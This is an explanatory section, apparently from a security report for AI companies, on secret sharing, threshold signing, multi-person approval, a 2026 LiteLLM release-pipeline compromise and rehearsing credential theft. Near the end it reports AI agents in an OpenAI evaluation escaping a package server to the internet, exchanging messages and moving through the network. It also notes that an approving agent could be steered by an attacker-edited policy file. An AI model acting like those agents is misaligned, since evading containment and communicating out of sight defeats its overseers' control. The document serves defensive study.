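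With threshold signing, each holder uses a part of the key to calculate part of a signature. The holders combine only these results, so the whole key doesn't have to exist anywhere.

#### Splitting a secret

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes the usual way to split a key. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who splits it picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line

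f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three holders get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13 modulo 11 = 2
- f(3) = 16 modulo 11 = 5

Two points determine a line. If the holders of f(1) and f(3) combine their values, they see a change of 5 − 10 = −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from 10 gives f(0) = 7. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

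One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 10 can draw a line through that point from any starting value between 0 and 10, and all of those values are equally likely. To require three holders instead of two, the splitter adds a random x² term, because three points are needed to determine a parabola. In general, requiring k holders takes a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems replace the modulus 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

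#### Signing without assembling the key

The toy RSA key from the section on issuing keys can show how threshold signing works. Its private number was d = 2753, and it turned the hash 2790 into the signature 65. Suppose that one holder gets 1000 and another gets 1753, which add up to 2753. Each calculates a partial result:

2790¹⁰⁰⁰ mod 3233 = 1904

2790¹⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 3177

Anyone can then multiply the two:

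1904 × 3177 mod 3233 = 65

The signature is the same as before, so verifiers need no new software. In this version both holders have to take part, and whoever split 2753 knew the whole key. More elaborate protocols let any k of n holders sign and create their parts jointly, so nobody ever has the whole key. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one k-of-n protocol, FROST, in 2024.

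Like a hardware security module, threshold signing protects the key but doesn't stop misuse of the signing service. Each holder's machine must therefore independently check that a request is legitimate.

### The ceremony for the DNS root key

ICANN uses the DNS root key, whose replacement an earlier section described, in a public ceremony about four times a year. It alternates between a site in California and one in Virginia. A typical ceremony runs as follows:

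1. Staff, witnesses and volunteers enter a secure room while cameras stream the proceedings.
2. Two staff members each open a different safe. One safe contains the hardware security module that holds the key. The other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate it.
3. At least three of the site's seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community and not ICANN employees, unlock their boxes. They check that the serial numbers on the sealed bags match those in the records of the last ceremony.
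4. An administrator connects the module to a laptop that has no hard disk, and the officers' cards activate the module.
5. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, has sent a file of the public keys it will use for the next three months. Participants read out the file's hash and compare it with Verisign's, so that nobody can substitute other keys.
6. The module signs the keys, and the administrator sends the signatures to Verisign.
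7. The participants seal the equipment and cards in new bags and lock them away. A witness logs each step, and ICANN publishes the records.

The module holds the whole root key, and the officers' cards contain no part of it. The hardware requires three of the seven cards before the key can be used. When ICANN set up the system in 2010, it split the key that unlocks the backup copies among seven other volunteers, and any five parts are enough to unlock them.

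This elaborate routine is practical because the root key is used only once a quarter, to sign a batch of keys that Verisign's systems then use for everyday signatures. An AI company could hold a similar ceremony whenever the offline root of its internal certificate authority has to sign an intermediate certificate.

### Dual control at certificate authorities

Public certificate authorities must follow the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements. Under these rules, only people in trusted roles may back up, store or recover an authority's private key, and at least two of them must act together in a physically secure place. When an authority creates a root key, its staff follow a written script, and either an auditor watches or the staff record the whole process on video. A root may sign a certificate only when an authorised person deliberately gives the command.

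The rules don't require two people to approve each website's certificate. Software issues most of these certificates automatically, and with 47-day lifetimes nobody could issue them all by hand. The intruder at DigiNotar made the company's own servers issue certificates, and an attacker who did the same wouldn't need to defeat dual control over the signing key.

### How many approvers an attacker needs

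Suppose that any k of n approvers can authorise a credential, and that an attacker controls each approver's account with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker controls at least k accounts is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n.

With p = 5% and a rule that accepts any two of five approvers, an attacker has a 2.3% chance of controlling enough accounts to approve a request. If any two of 50 engineers can approve, the chance rises to 72%, because an attacker would control an average of 2.5 of the 50 accounts and needs only two. The risk therefore depends on both the number of eligible approvers and the number of approvals required.

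The formula assumes that each compromise is independent. But one theft can expose many approvers, for example if they all log in through the same identity provider or if one server stores all their tokens. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of a theft that exposes all of them.

| Approvals needed | Independent compromises only | With a 1% chance of a shared theft |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
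| Any 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Any 2 of 50 | 72% | 72% |

Under the three-of-five rule, the shared theft accounts for about nine-tenths of the total risk. Requiring a fourth approval would lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Such a company would reduce its risk more by giving approvers separate devices, or hardware keys that nobody can copy, than by requiring more approvals.

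### The October 2026 LiteLLM release

On 21 October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's release pipeline to publish a malicious version of the model gateway. The pipeline required two people to approve a release, and the attackers satisfied that rule with two stolen tokens.

After the March 2026 theft described in the previous section, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish to PyPI, and began signing its container images. These measures all worked technically in October, but the pipeline built, signed and published the malware as if it were a normal release.

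#### From a published key to an owner's token

The project's own account, Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), begins on 27 May, when someone saved a configuration file containing a master key to a public repository. The key gave access to a deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that ran coding agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

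The agents needed a GitHub credential to propose code changes. Staff had given them an unrestricted token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token.

The token was created after its owner had completed multi-factor authentication, and GitHub didn't require a second factor again, even for sensitive changes. The attacker then planted automated jobs in internal repositories to collect other secrets, and obtained similar tokens from two engineers this way.

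#### Two approvals from one attacker

The attacker wanted the pipeline to build from a different repository, Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The pipeline's repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

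A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had loosened this rule to send out fixes more often, letting one engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. According to Help Net Security, a third account deleted the pipeline's records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

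The malicious package reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of victims is probably lower. The malware collected cloud logins and AI providers' keys whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

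#### Whether the stricter rule would have held

Keeping the stricter rule would probably not have prevented the release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove that rule too. They think the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous log entries. The device-locked account would therefore have forced the attacker to make one more visible change, which might have raised an alarm sooner.

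The two approvals were not independent, because the attacker had used the owner's token to steal the engineers' tokens. This was the shared theft in the calculation above, and the attacker could have used the same three tokens to satisfy a rule requiring three engineers. Either revoking the master key in May or giving the agents a service account that could only propose changes would have blocked the attacker's route.

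#### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. It then set out to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier. Jensen and Wang later corrected LiteLLM's early statements, which had suggested that the tokens leaked through logs.

On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key it uses to sign its container images. Since mid-November it has signed releases without a stored key. This removes a key that could be stolen, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker used the genuine pipeline to do the signing.

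The project also opened a private registry on 12 November. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer's *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (2026) explains that customers will receive fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does, because attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Early access addresses a different danger from stolen approvals, although enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private release avoided the October malware.

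### What AI laboratories have promised

In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under the design it described, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the best known early study of the subject. It described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access, which also reduces n in the calculation above.

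Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. Their statements differ in how much they commit to:

| Company | Document and date | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, June 2024 | Granting access to storage that holds sensitive research weights requires approval from several parties |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Recommends RAND's security levels for models with dangerous capabilities, at a level that depends on the capability |
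| Anthropic | *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, May 2025 | Lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 controls |

The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and left out details the calculation needs, such as how many people can approve a request and who can change the rule. Anthropic also amended its safety policy in May 2025 so that this level of protection no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders. Two-party authorisation is partly a defence against insiders and may still stop some sophisticated ones, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

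Anthropic has moved towards fewer human approvals for code changes. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship, a set of AI agents that can review code changes and approve routine ones under a policy the customer writes. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) describes the company's internal rules. Changes to written instructions may need no human approval once automatic checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two. These rules do not cover access to weights or administrator accounts, but they still affect credentials because anyone who can change a pipeline can use its identity, as UNC6426 did.

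### How carefully approvers look

The calculation treats an approver as safe unless an attacker controls their account, but approvers can also accept a bad request because they see dozens of good ones and stop reading.

Some of the best evidence on multi-person approval comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports direct observations of 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. The first nurse told the second what to expect in 92.5% of these cases, and the second nurse checked independently in only 1%. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

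Errors were less likely when nurses chose to do a second check that no rule required. The nurses may have picked the cases that worried them and paid more attention. The study was observational and about medicines rather than credentials, but the finding suggests that a company should ask for approvals rarely enough that each one still seems unusual.

Evidence from computing is more relevant but concerns a simpler decision. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept the first login prompt an attacker sends to their phone. If approvers behaved the same way, an attacker who controlled one engineer's account and asked 50 colleagues for a second approval would get one about 40% of the time. With five colleagues, the chance would be about 5%. Microsoft addressed the problem by making users type in a number shown on the login screen, which someone who didn't start the login can't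 see.

Careful approvers can still approve the wrong action if their screen shows false information. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The hackers had altered the web page that the signers used, so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different one. Like LiteLLM's stolen tokens, the altered page was a shared cause of failure, so more signers looking at the same page wouldn't have helped. The DNS ceremony guards against this by having people compare the file's hash with a value from a separate source.

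#### AI agents as approvers

An AI agent doesn't get bored when it has many requests to review. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team merged more than twice as many changes between June and September, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. Anthropic says approval had become the bottleneck because Claude writes most of the team's code.

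Those figures are good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about attacks, because a team reverses only the changes it knows are bad. Claude Ship also reads its approval policy from a file in the code repository, so an attacker who can edit that file can decide what the agent will approve. A company should therefore require human approval for changes to the policy. A second agent running the same model would add little as an approver, since text that deceives the first will probably deceive the second.

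### Delay in emergencies

Opponents of multi-person approval point out that it can slow defenders down most when they need to act fastest. LiteLLM's malicious container images stayed online almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because staff had to wake the people with access to the container registry. The delay happened because too few people had access, not because of an approval rule, but a rule would have had the same effect.

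The delay depends on how many approvers there are as well as how many must agree. Suppose that each approver has a 30% chance of being unreachable at night:

| Approvals needed | Chance that too few approvers are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough of them (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 51% | 0.25% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.12% |
| Any 3 of 10 | 0.16% | 1.2% |

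A rule that requires approval from both of two people will fail about every other night. Requiring any three of ten people is more reliable and harder to compromise than requiring any two of five, but it means training more people and protecting more accounts.

Companies can avoid much of the delay by requiring approval only for actions that grant access. A single responder could then revoke a credential, disable an account or pull a release, but restoring any of them would take two people. A malicious insider could misuse this power to cause an outage, but an outage is usually easier to reverse than the theft of a model's weights.

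Even ICANN has had to adapt its procedure. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe in California delayed a ceremony by four days. Two months later, the pandemic kept most of the crypto officers from travelling, so some mailed the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN staff. The module then signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. ICANN gave up some of the separation between people to keep the system running, but it did so in public and with enough time to plan, advantages that a company improvising during an attack does not have.

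### Accounts that bypass the rule

Almost every approval system has someone who can switch it off, and that person's account can matter more than all the approvers' accounts together. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM's GitHub organisation had two owners. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any given account, the chance of controlling at least one owner's account is 9.75%, about four times the chance of controlling two of five approvers' accounts. The owners would therefore be the easier target.

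Approval forces an attacker to do something visible, though some companies conclude that it is mostly for show. At LiteLLM, the attacker had to use the owner's token to disable the pipeline's protections before changing the pipeline. This helps the company only if someone gets an alert and can act on it before the release goes out.

It is better to require as many approvals for removing an approval requirement as for the act it protects. Where the software doesn't allow this, a company can make sure nobody uses the owner's account for daily work and never give its token to a program. It can also split the account's password among several people by Shamir's method, so that bypassing the rule takes k of the n holders instead of one person. The holders have to combine their shares to log in, so they should do it on a clean machine and change the password afterwards.

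## Rehearsing a compromise

In a compromise exercise, an organisation acts as if someone had stolen a particular credential. Staff might talk through their response, actually replace the credential, or try to detect a colleague who is secretly using it. The aim is to find problems, such as a forgotten server or an alarm that fails to go off, before an attacker does. Cloudflare found the four credentials it had missed only after intruders had used them.

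### Forms of exercise

| Exercise | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | A facilitator describes a theft in stages, and staff explain what they would do | Unclear authority, missing contacts, disagreement about when to shut services down | Whether the steps work, or how long they take |
| Live replacement | Engineers replace a production key against the clock | Forgotten services, slow caches, missing permissions | Whether anyone would have noticed the theft |
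| Test team with a "stolen" credential | Authorised testers receive a working credential and see how far they get | The credential's real reach, and whether monitoring catches its misuse | Routes the testers didn't try, and how fast staff could replace the credential |
| Decoy credentials | Staff plant credentials that no program uses and wait for an alarm | Whether an alarm goes off and a person responds | Thefts by someone who never tries a decoy |

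Tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through a compromise, are inexpensive and can't break anything, so most companies can start with them. But the Cloud Security Alliance argues that an exercise ending in "and then we revoke it" doesn't count unless the team can actually revoke the credential.

A test team is well suited to examining credentials whose permissions nobody fully understands. If Hugging Face had given testers the service account token of one of its dataset workers, the testers could have found that they could use it to read the secret holding the connector's credential.

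#### Decoys

A decoy credential looks real but has no useful permissions. Because no program needs it, any attempt to use it is suspicious. In April 2025, an alarm from one of its decoys alerted Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, that an intruder had stolen secrets from its build jobs.

Decoys work best against a thief who tries many secrets. Suppose that a company hides four decoys among 136 real values, and a thief picks 20 of the 140 at random. The chance of trying at least one decoy is

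1 − C(136, 20)/C(140, 20) ≈ 46%

With 50 attempts it rises to 83%. A thief who wants one particular signing key, and recognises it, may never touch a decoy. Some decoys are also recognisable. An AWS key's identifier encodes the account it belongs to, and Truffle Security has used this to identify some well-known decoys without setting them off.

Staff should occasionally use a decoy credential themselves to check that the alarm pages someone. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the July 2026 intrusion but paged nobody, and a decoy's alarm could fail in the same way.

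### A live exercise for a signing key

Suppose that 40 services accept tokens from the training cluster described in the first section, and the company wants to rehearse the theft of the cluster's signing key, key-2026-11. A referee keeps time and can stop the exercise, but takes no part in the work. The results below are invented.

1. On Monday at 10:00, a tester uses the key to sign a token that the issuer has no record of, then presents it to the storage service. The token belongs to an account with no permissions. Nobody notices within 24 hours.
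2. On Tuesday at 10:00, the referee tells the engineer on call that someone has copied the key, and gives no other help.
3. The team looks for every service that trusts the key. By 11:30 it has found 36 by searching settings files and 30 by searching a month of request logs. Since 27 are on both lists, it knows of 39 in total.
4. By 12:00 the team has created a new key, withdrawn the old public key and cleared the stored copies.
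5. A small program presents a harmless token signed with the old key to each known service once a minute. By 12:20 all 39 reject it.
6. The team lists everything that broke. Six services lost access, one of them for 50 minutes. Each problem gets an owner, and the next exercise tests the repair.

The team could easily declare success at 12:20, but its two lists suggest that a service is missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two separate catches. If the searches are independent, the total is about

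36 × 30 / 27 = 40

The team therefore searches every machine for the text of the old public key, and at 15:10 finds it in a backup service, where an administrator had pasted it by hand. The backup service rejects the old key from 15:20.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to detect the theft | Not detected within 24 hours |
| Time to find every dependent service | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| Time until the old key fails everywhere | 5 hours 20 minutes |
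| Services interrupted | 6, for up to 50 minutes |

The estimate can be too low because an undocumented service that rarely receives requests is likely to be missing from both lists.

The referee can end the exercise by publishing the old public key again, which wouldn't be safe after a real theft. The company should practise this in a test cluster first, in case it doesn't work.

Companies that don't time credential replacement have to guess how long it takes. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 24% of organisations said they take more than 24 hours to rotate or revoke a credential after a possible exposure, and 30% said they need more than a day just to assess a serious leak.

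### Certificate authorities under a deadline

Public certificate authorities provide the best evidence of what happens when many credentials need replacing at short notice. Their rules require them to revoke faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, even if nobody has stolen a key. Customers who don't install a replacement in time may lose service.

#### DigiCert in July 2024

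A certificate authority has to confirm that a customer controls a domain name before it issues a certificate. In one method, the customer adds a record with a random value to the domain's DNS settings (DigiCert, 2024). In some cases DigiCert had left out an underscore that belonged before the value. This small mistake made 83,267 certificates invalid under the rules, and DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke them. The certificates belonged to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

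Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, gives the timeline in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It has a list of affected certificates and warns customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop the revocation |
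| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for every customer to as much as 120 hours |
| 3 August, evening | It has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

DigiCert took about 20 hours to identify the certificates and contact their owners. It started the 24-hour clock only when it had the list. The query was easy, but the only team with access to the data wasn't readily available. A live exercise could have exposed this problem without revoking anything.

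Many customers missed the warning because they thought the email was phishing or didn't log in to see the banner on their account page. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, though some with automated systems also needed more than 24 hours.

The court order concerned one customer, Alegeus Technologies. After DigiCert agreed to delay for Alegeus, other customers asked for exceptions too. DigiCert had no process for judging these requests, and reviewing them took time away from replacing certificates. On 1 August it gave up and extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone who hadn't finished.

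#### SHECA and Microsoft in 2025

In October 2025, the Chinese certificate authority SHECA had five days to revoke 6,920 certificates and missed the deadline despite having a written plan. The plan, published in August, relied on partner companies to run a daily script that would find affected certificates and request replacements. According to SHECA's incident report, *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025), it told China Mobile Cloud to run the script on 9 October and learned that the company had never built it.

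China Mobile Cloud wrote the script the next day but couldn't install it until 14 October, after the deadline, because it had frozen network changes for a major event. When SHECA filed its report, 1,391 certificates were still valid, and 1,354 of them belonged to China Mobile Cloud. A test in August would probably have revealed the missing script. SHECA promised to test every partner by mid-November.

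A typing error in a policy document from Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's certificate authority, meant that about 100 million certificates didn't match its stated practice, although the certificates worked as intended. The rules gave Microsoft five days to revoke the 75 million that were still valid. Microsoft decided it couldn't do so safely, because its revocation lists would have grown to more than 600 MB and some software would have failed to process them.

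Microsoft instead planned to revoke the certificates in batches from May to November 2025. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million, and another 36.9 million had expired before it reached them. Microsoft had known about the risk from earlier planning, but had not finished its fix, which was to split the revocation lists into smaller parts. It had a playbook for mass revocation but hadn't validated it at this scale. It added exercises to its list of fixes.

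#### What carries over to stolen keys

In all three cases, the certificates broke a rule but no attacker was using them, so customers had less reason to hurry than they would after a theft. Some delays were deliberate. A company replacing its own internal key doesn't have to persuade thousands of customers, although Microsoft's case suggests that large organisations can struggle even when they control much of the system.

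Such problems can also arise when few people are at work. DigiCert filed its first report on a Sunday evening in Utah, where it is based, and SHECA's deadline fell just after a public holiday. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) describes how a fault in a supplier's software led to a mass revocation on Good Friday, 3 April 2026. A company that rehearses only on weekday mornings won't find out whether it can reach the right people at other times.

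### Rules that require tested plans

In December 2024, Mozilla proposed that certificate authorities test themselves by revoking real customers' certificates. *MRSP 3.0* (2024), a draft by Mozilla's Ben Wilson for public discussion, would have required each authority to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates a year within five days. By the count of one participant in the discussion, 20 authorities had been late with revocations in 2024, in 30 incidents.

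Supporters of the plan wanted to find customers who couldn't cope with an emergency before one happened. Opponents said customers weren't paying certificate authorities to take their websites offline. One participant suggested that authorities replace certificates without revoking the old ones, but another, Matt Palmer, objected that nobody could then verify that customers had switched.

Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, a large authority, pointed out that staff could simply telephone the owners of 30 certificates, so the exercise wouldn't test the procedure for 30,000. A sample of 30 would also miss rare problems. If 5% of customers can't replace a certificate in time, the chance of finding at least one is

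1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If only 0.1% of customers can't, the chance is 3%. A company that tests its emergency plan on a few API keys has the same problem.

Mozilla dropped the random revocations. Its 2025 policy instead required certificate authorities to test a mass-revocation plan regularly and have an outsider assess it, according to Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* set a deadline of 1 September 2025 for completing the plan.

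The CA/Browser Forum then wrote a similar duty into the rules for all public web certificates. Twenty-nine authorities voted for CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), none voted against it, and Entrust abstained. Since 1 December 2025, authorities have had to declare that they keep such a plan and test it every year. The rule, *Mass Revocation Plans*, says that the plan must cover:

- measurable conditions for starting the plan
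- current contact details for customers, and ways to notify them
- which steps are automatic and which need a person
- target times for each stage, from first assessment to final review
- staff roles and training
- an annual test, and how the authority will use its lessons

The rule lets authorities test through discussions, simulations or separate test systems, and the tests must not revoke certificates that customers are using. An authority can therefore satisfy the rule without learning whether its customers' systems would keep working if their certificates were revoked.

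Certificate authorities don't have to publish their plans, though auditors can ask to see them. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced more detailed audit reports for audit periods starting in July 2027 or later. The reports will include the results of tests on an authority's controls, but Mozilla expects to read them only when it has a reason to.

#### Let's Encrypt's simulation

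Let's Encrypt (2026) found a way to involve real customers in its annual exercise without cutting anyone off. It pretended to have missed a new limit on how long it could reuse checks of domain control. It stopped issuing certificates on its test system, simulated a repair, and planned to revoke the affected test certificates. It also planned to send an early-renewal signal, called ARI, for real certificates. Software that supports ARI should then replace those certificates at once.

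CertKit, a certificate-management company, reported in a post republished by SecuritySenses that the exercise covered three million certificates and that most customers' software didn't react. CertKit sells an alternative to that software, so its claim is weaker evidence than a count from Let's Encrypt would be. If the claim is right, most of the affected sites would have needed someone to step in during a real emergency.

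An AI company could copy this design by telling every program to fetch a new token early. Before withdrawing the old key, the company would check which programs had done so. That would reveal which programs can't renew on demand, without interrupting them. It wouldn't reveal which services still trust the old key.

A tabletop exercise would also not show whether the certificate authority's own equipment can handle a mass replacement. Let's Encrypt (2021) described upgrading its network and signing hardware so that it could replace 200 million certificates in 24 hours, or about 2,300 a second. The year before, a software error had put about three million of its certificates at risk of immediate revocation, according to *The Let's Encrypt certificate revocation scare* (Edge, 2020).

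### Whether to test on live systems

Live exercises can cause outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a test at Google in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to undo the change but failed because they had never tested the rollback procedure. They restored full access within an hour by another method.

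Supporters of live tests would count this as a success because the dependency already existed, and Google found it while the engineers who had caused the problem were watching. Google could not have chosen the time of a real theft, and SHECA could not choose when it learned that its partner's script was missing.

The strength of that reply depends on how likely a theft is and how much damage it could do. Let p be the annual chance of a theft, s the hours of the thief's access that the exercise would save, h the harm per hour, and c the cost of the exercise, including any outage. An annual exercise pays for itself when

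p × s × h > c

If the probability of a compromise is 1% and a $50,000 exercise would shorten the response by ten hours, the harm prevented has to exceed $500,000 an hour to justify the exercise. Few API keys could cause that much harm. An exercise for a signing key that gives access to the weight store might be justified, especially since the resulting repairs also make ordinary rotation safer.

A company can reduce c by running the exercise in a test cluster first, then in one production cluster before the rest. It eventually has to include production, because a test cluster won't contain services such as an old backup job with a key that somebody pasted in years ago.

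### Studies of exercises

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial in which they sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system over eight months. Some of those who clicked then saw training material. Employees assigned to training fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who weren't, and many closed the training page almost immediately.

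Medical simulations have done better. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies covering about 35,000 trainees. Compared with no training, simulation improved skills by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Its effect on patients was about half that size.

Replacing a signing key is more like practising a medical procedure than reading a web page after clicking a bad link, so the medical results are probably the better guide. But neither study tested how well a team replaces stolen credentials, and doctors usually repeat a procedure far more often than engineers replace a key in an emergency.

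*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment in which more than 130 professional testers attacked a network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether they told the testers about possible deception. Both the decoys and the warning slowed the attackers. The study used decoy computers, so it is only indirect evidence about decoy keys.

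Participants' opinions of an exercise are a poor substitute for such measurements. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of their own ability and outside assessments. In 13, the two had little, no or an inverse relationship. SHECA similarly reported that its response had gone "relatively smooth", although it missed the deadline. The times from a live exercise are harder to misjudge, but one fast result may only mean that the most experienced engineer was on call.

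### AI companies' plans for testing

After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI committed to regular automated security testing of its research environments. It is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in software, settings and supporting services, and it wants its test attacks to become more autonomous and continuous. It is also adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", and automated probes that check whether its controls still work.

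The package server shows why repeated tests are useful. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent got through to the internet. A single check on 6 July could have suggested that the repair had worked. A test team attacking the server continuously might have found the remaining flaw before the agent did.

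OpenAI's testing and monitoring measures don't include a timed replacement of a signing key. Its automated probes could provide part of that test by regularly presenting tokens signed with retired keys and raising an alarm whenever a service accepts one.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for periodic testing by independent expert attackers and for decoys to help secure the company's more capable models. Like OpenAI's plan, it focused on finding weaknesses and intruders, and set no target for how quickly staff should replace a stolen key.

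Some of OpenAI's problems called for a discussion rather than a technical test. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI is now defining who can pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to service, and a tabletop exercise could show whether staff agree on how to apply those rules.

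The company is also developing tools to halt evaluations quickly, although halting an agent doesn't disable a signing key that it has already shared.
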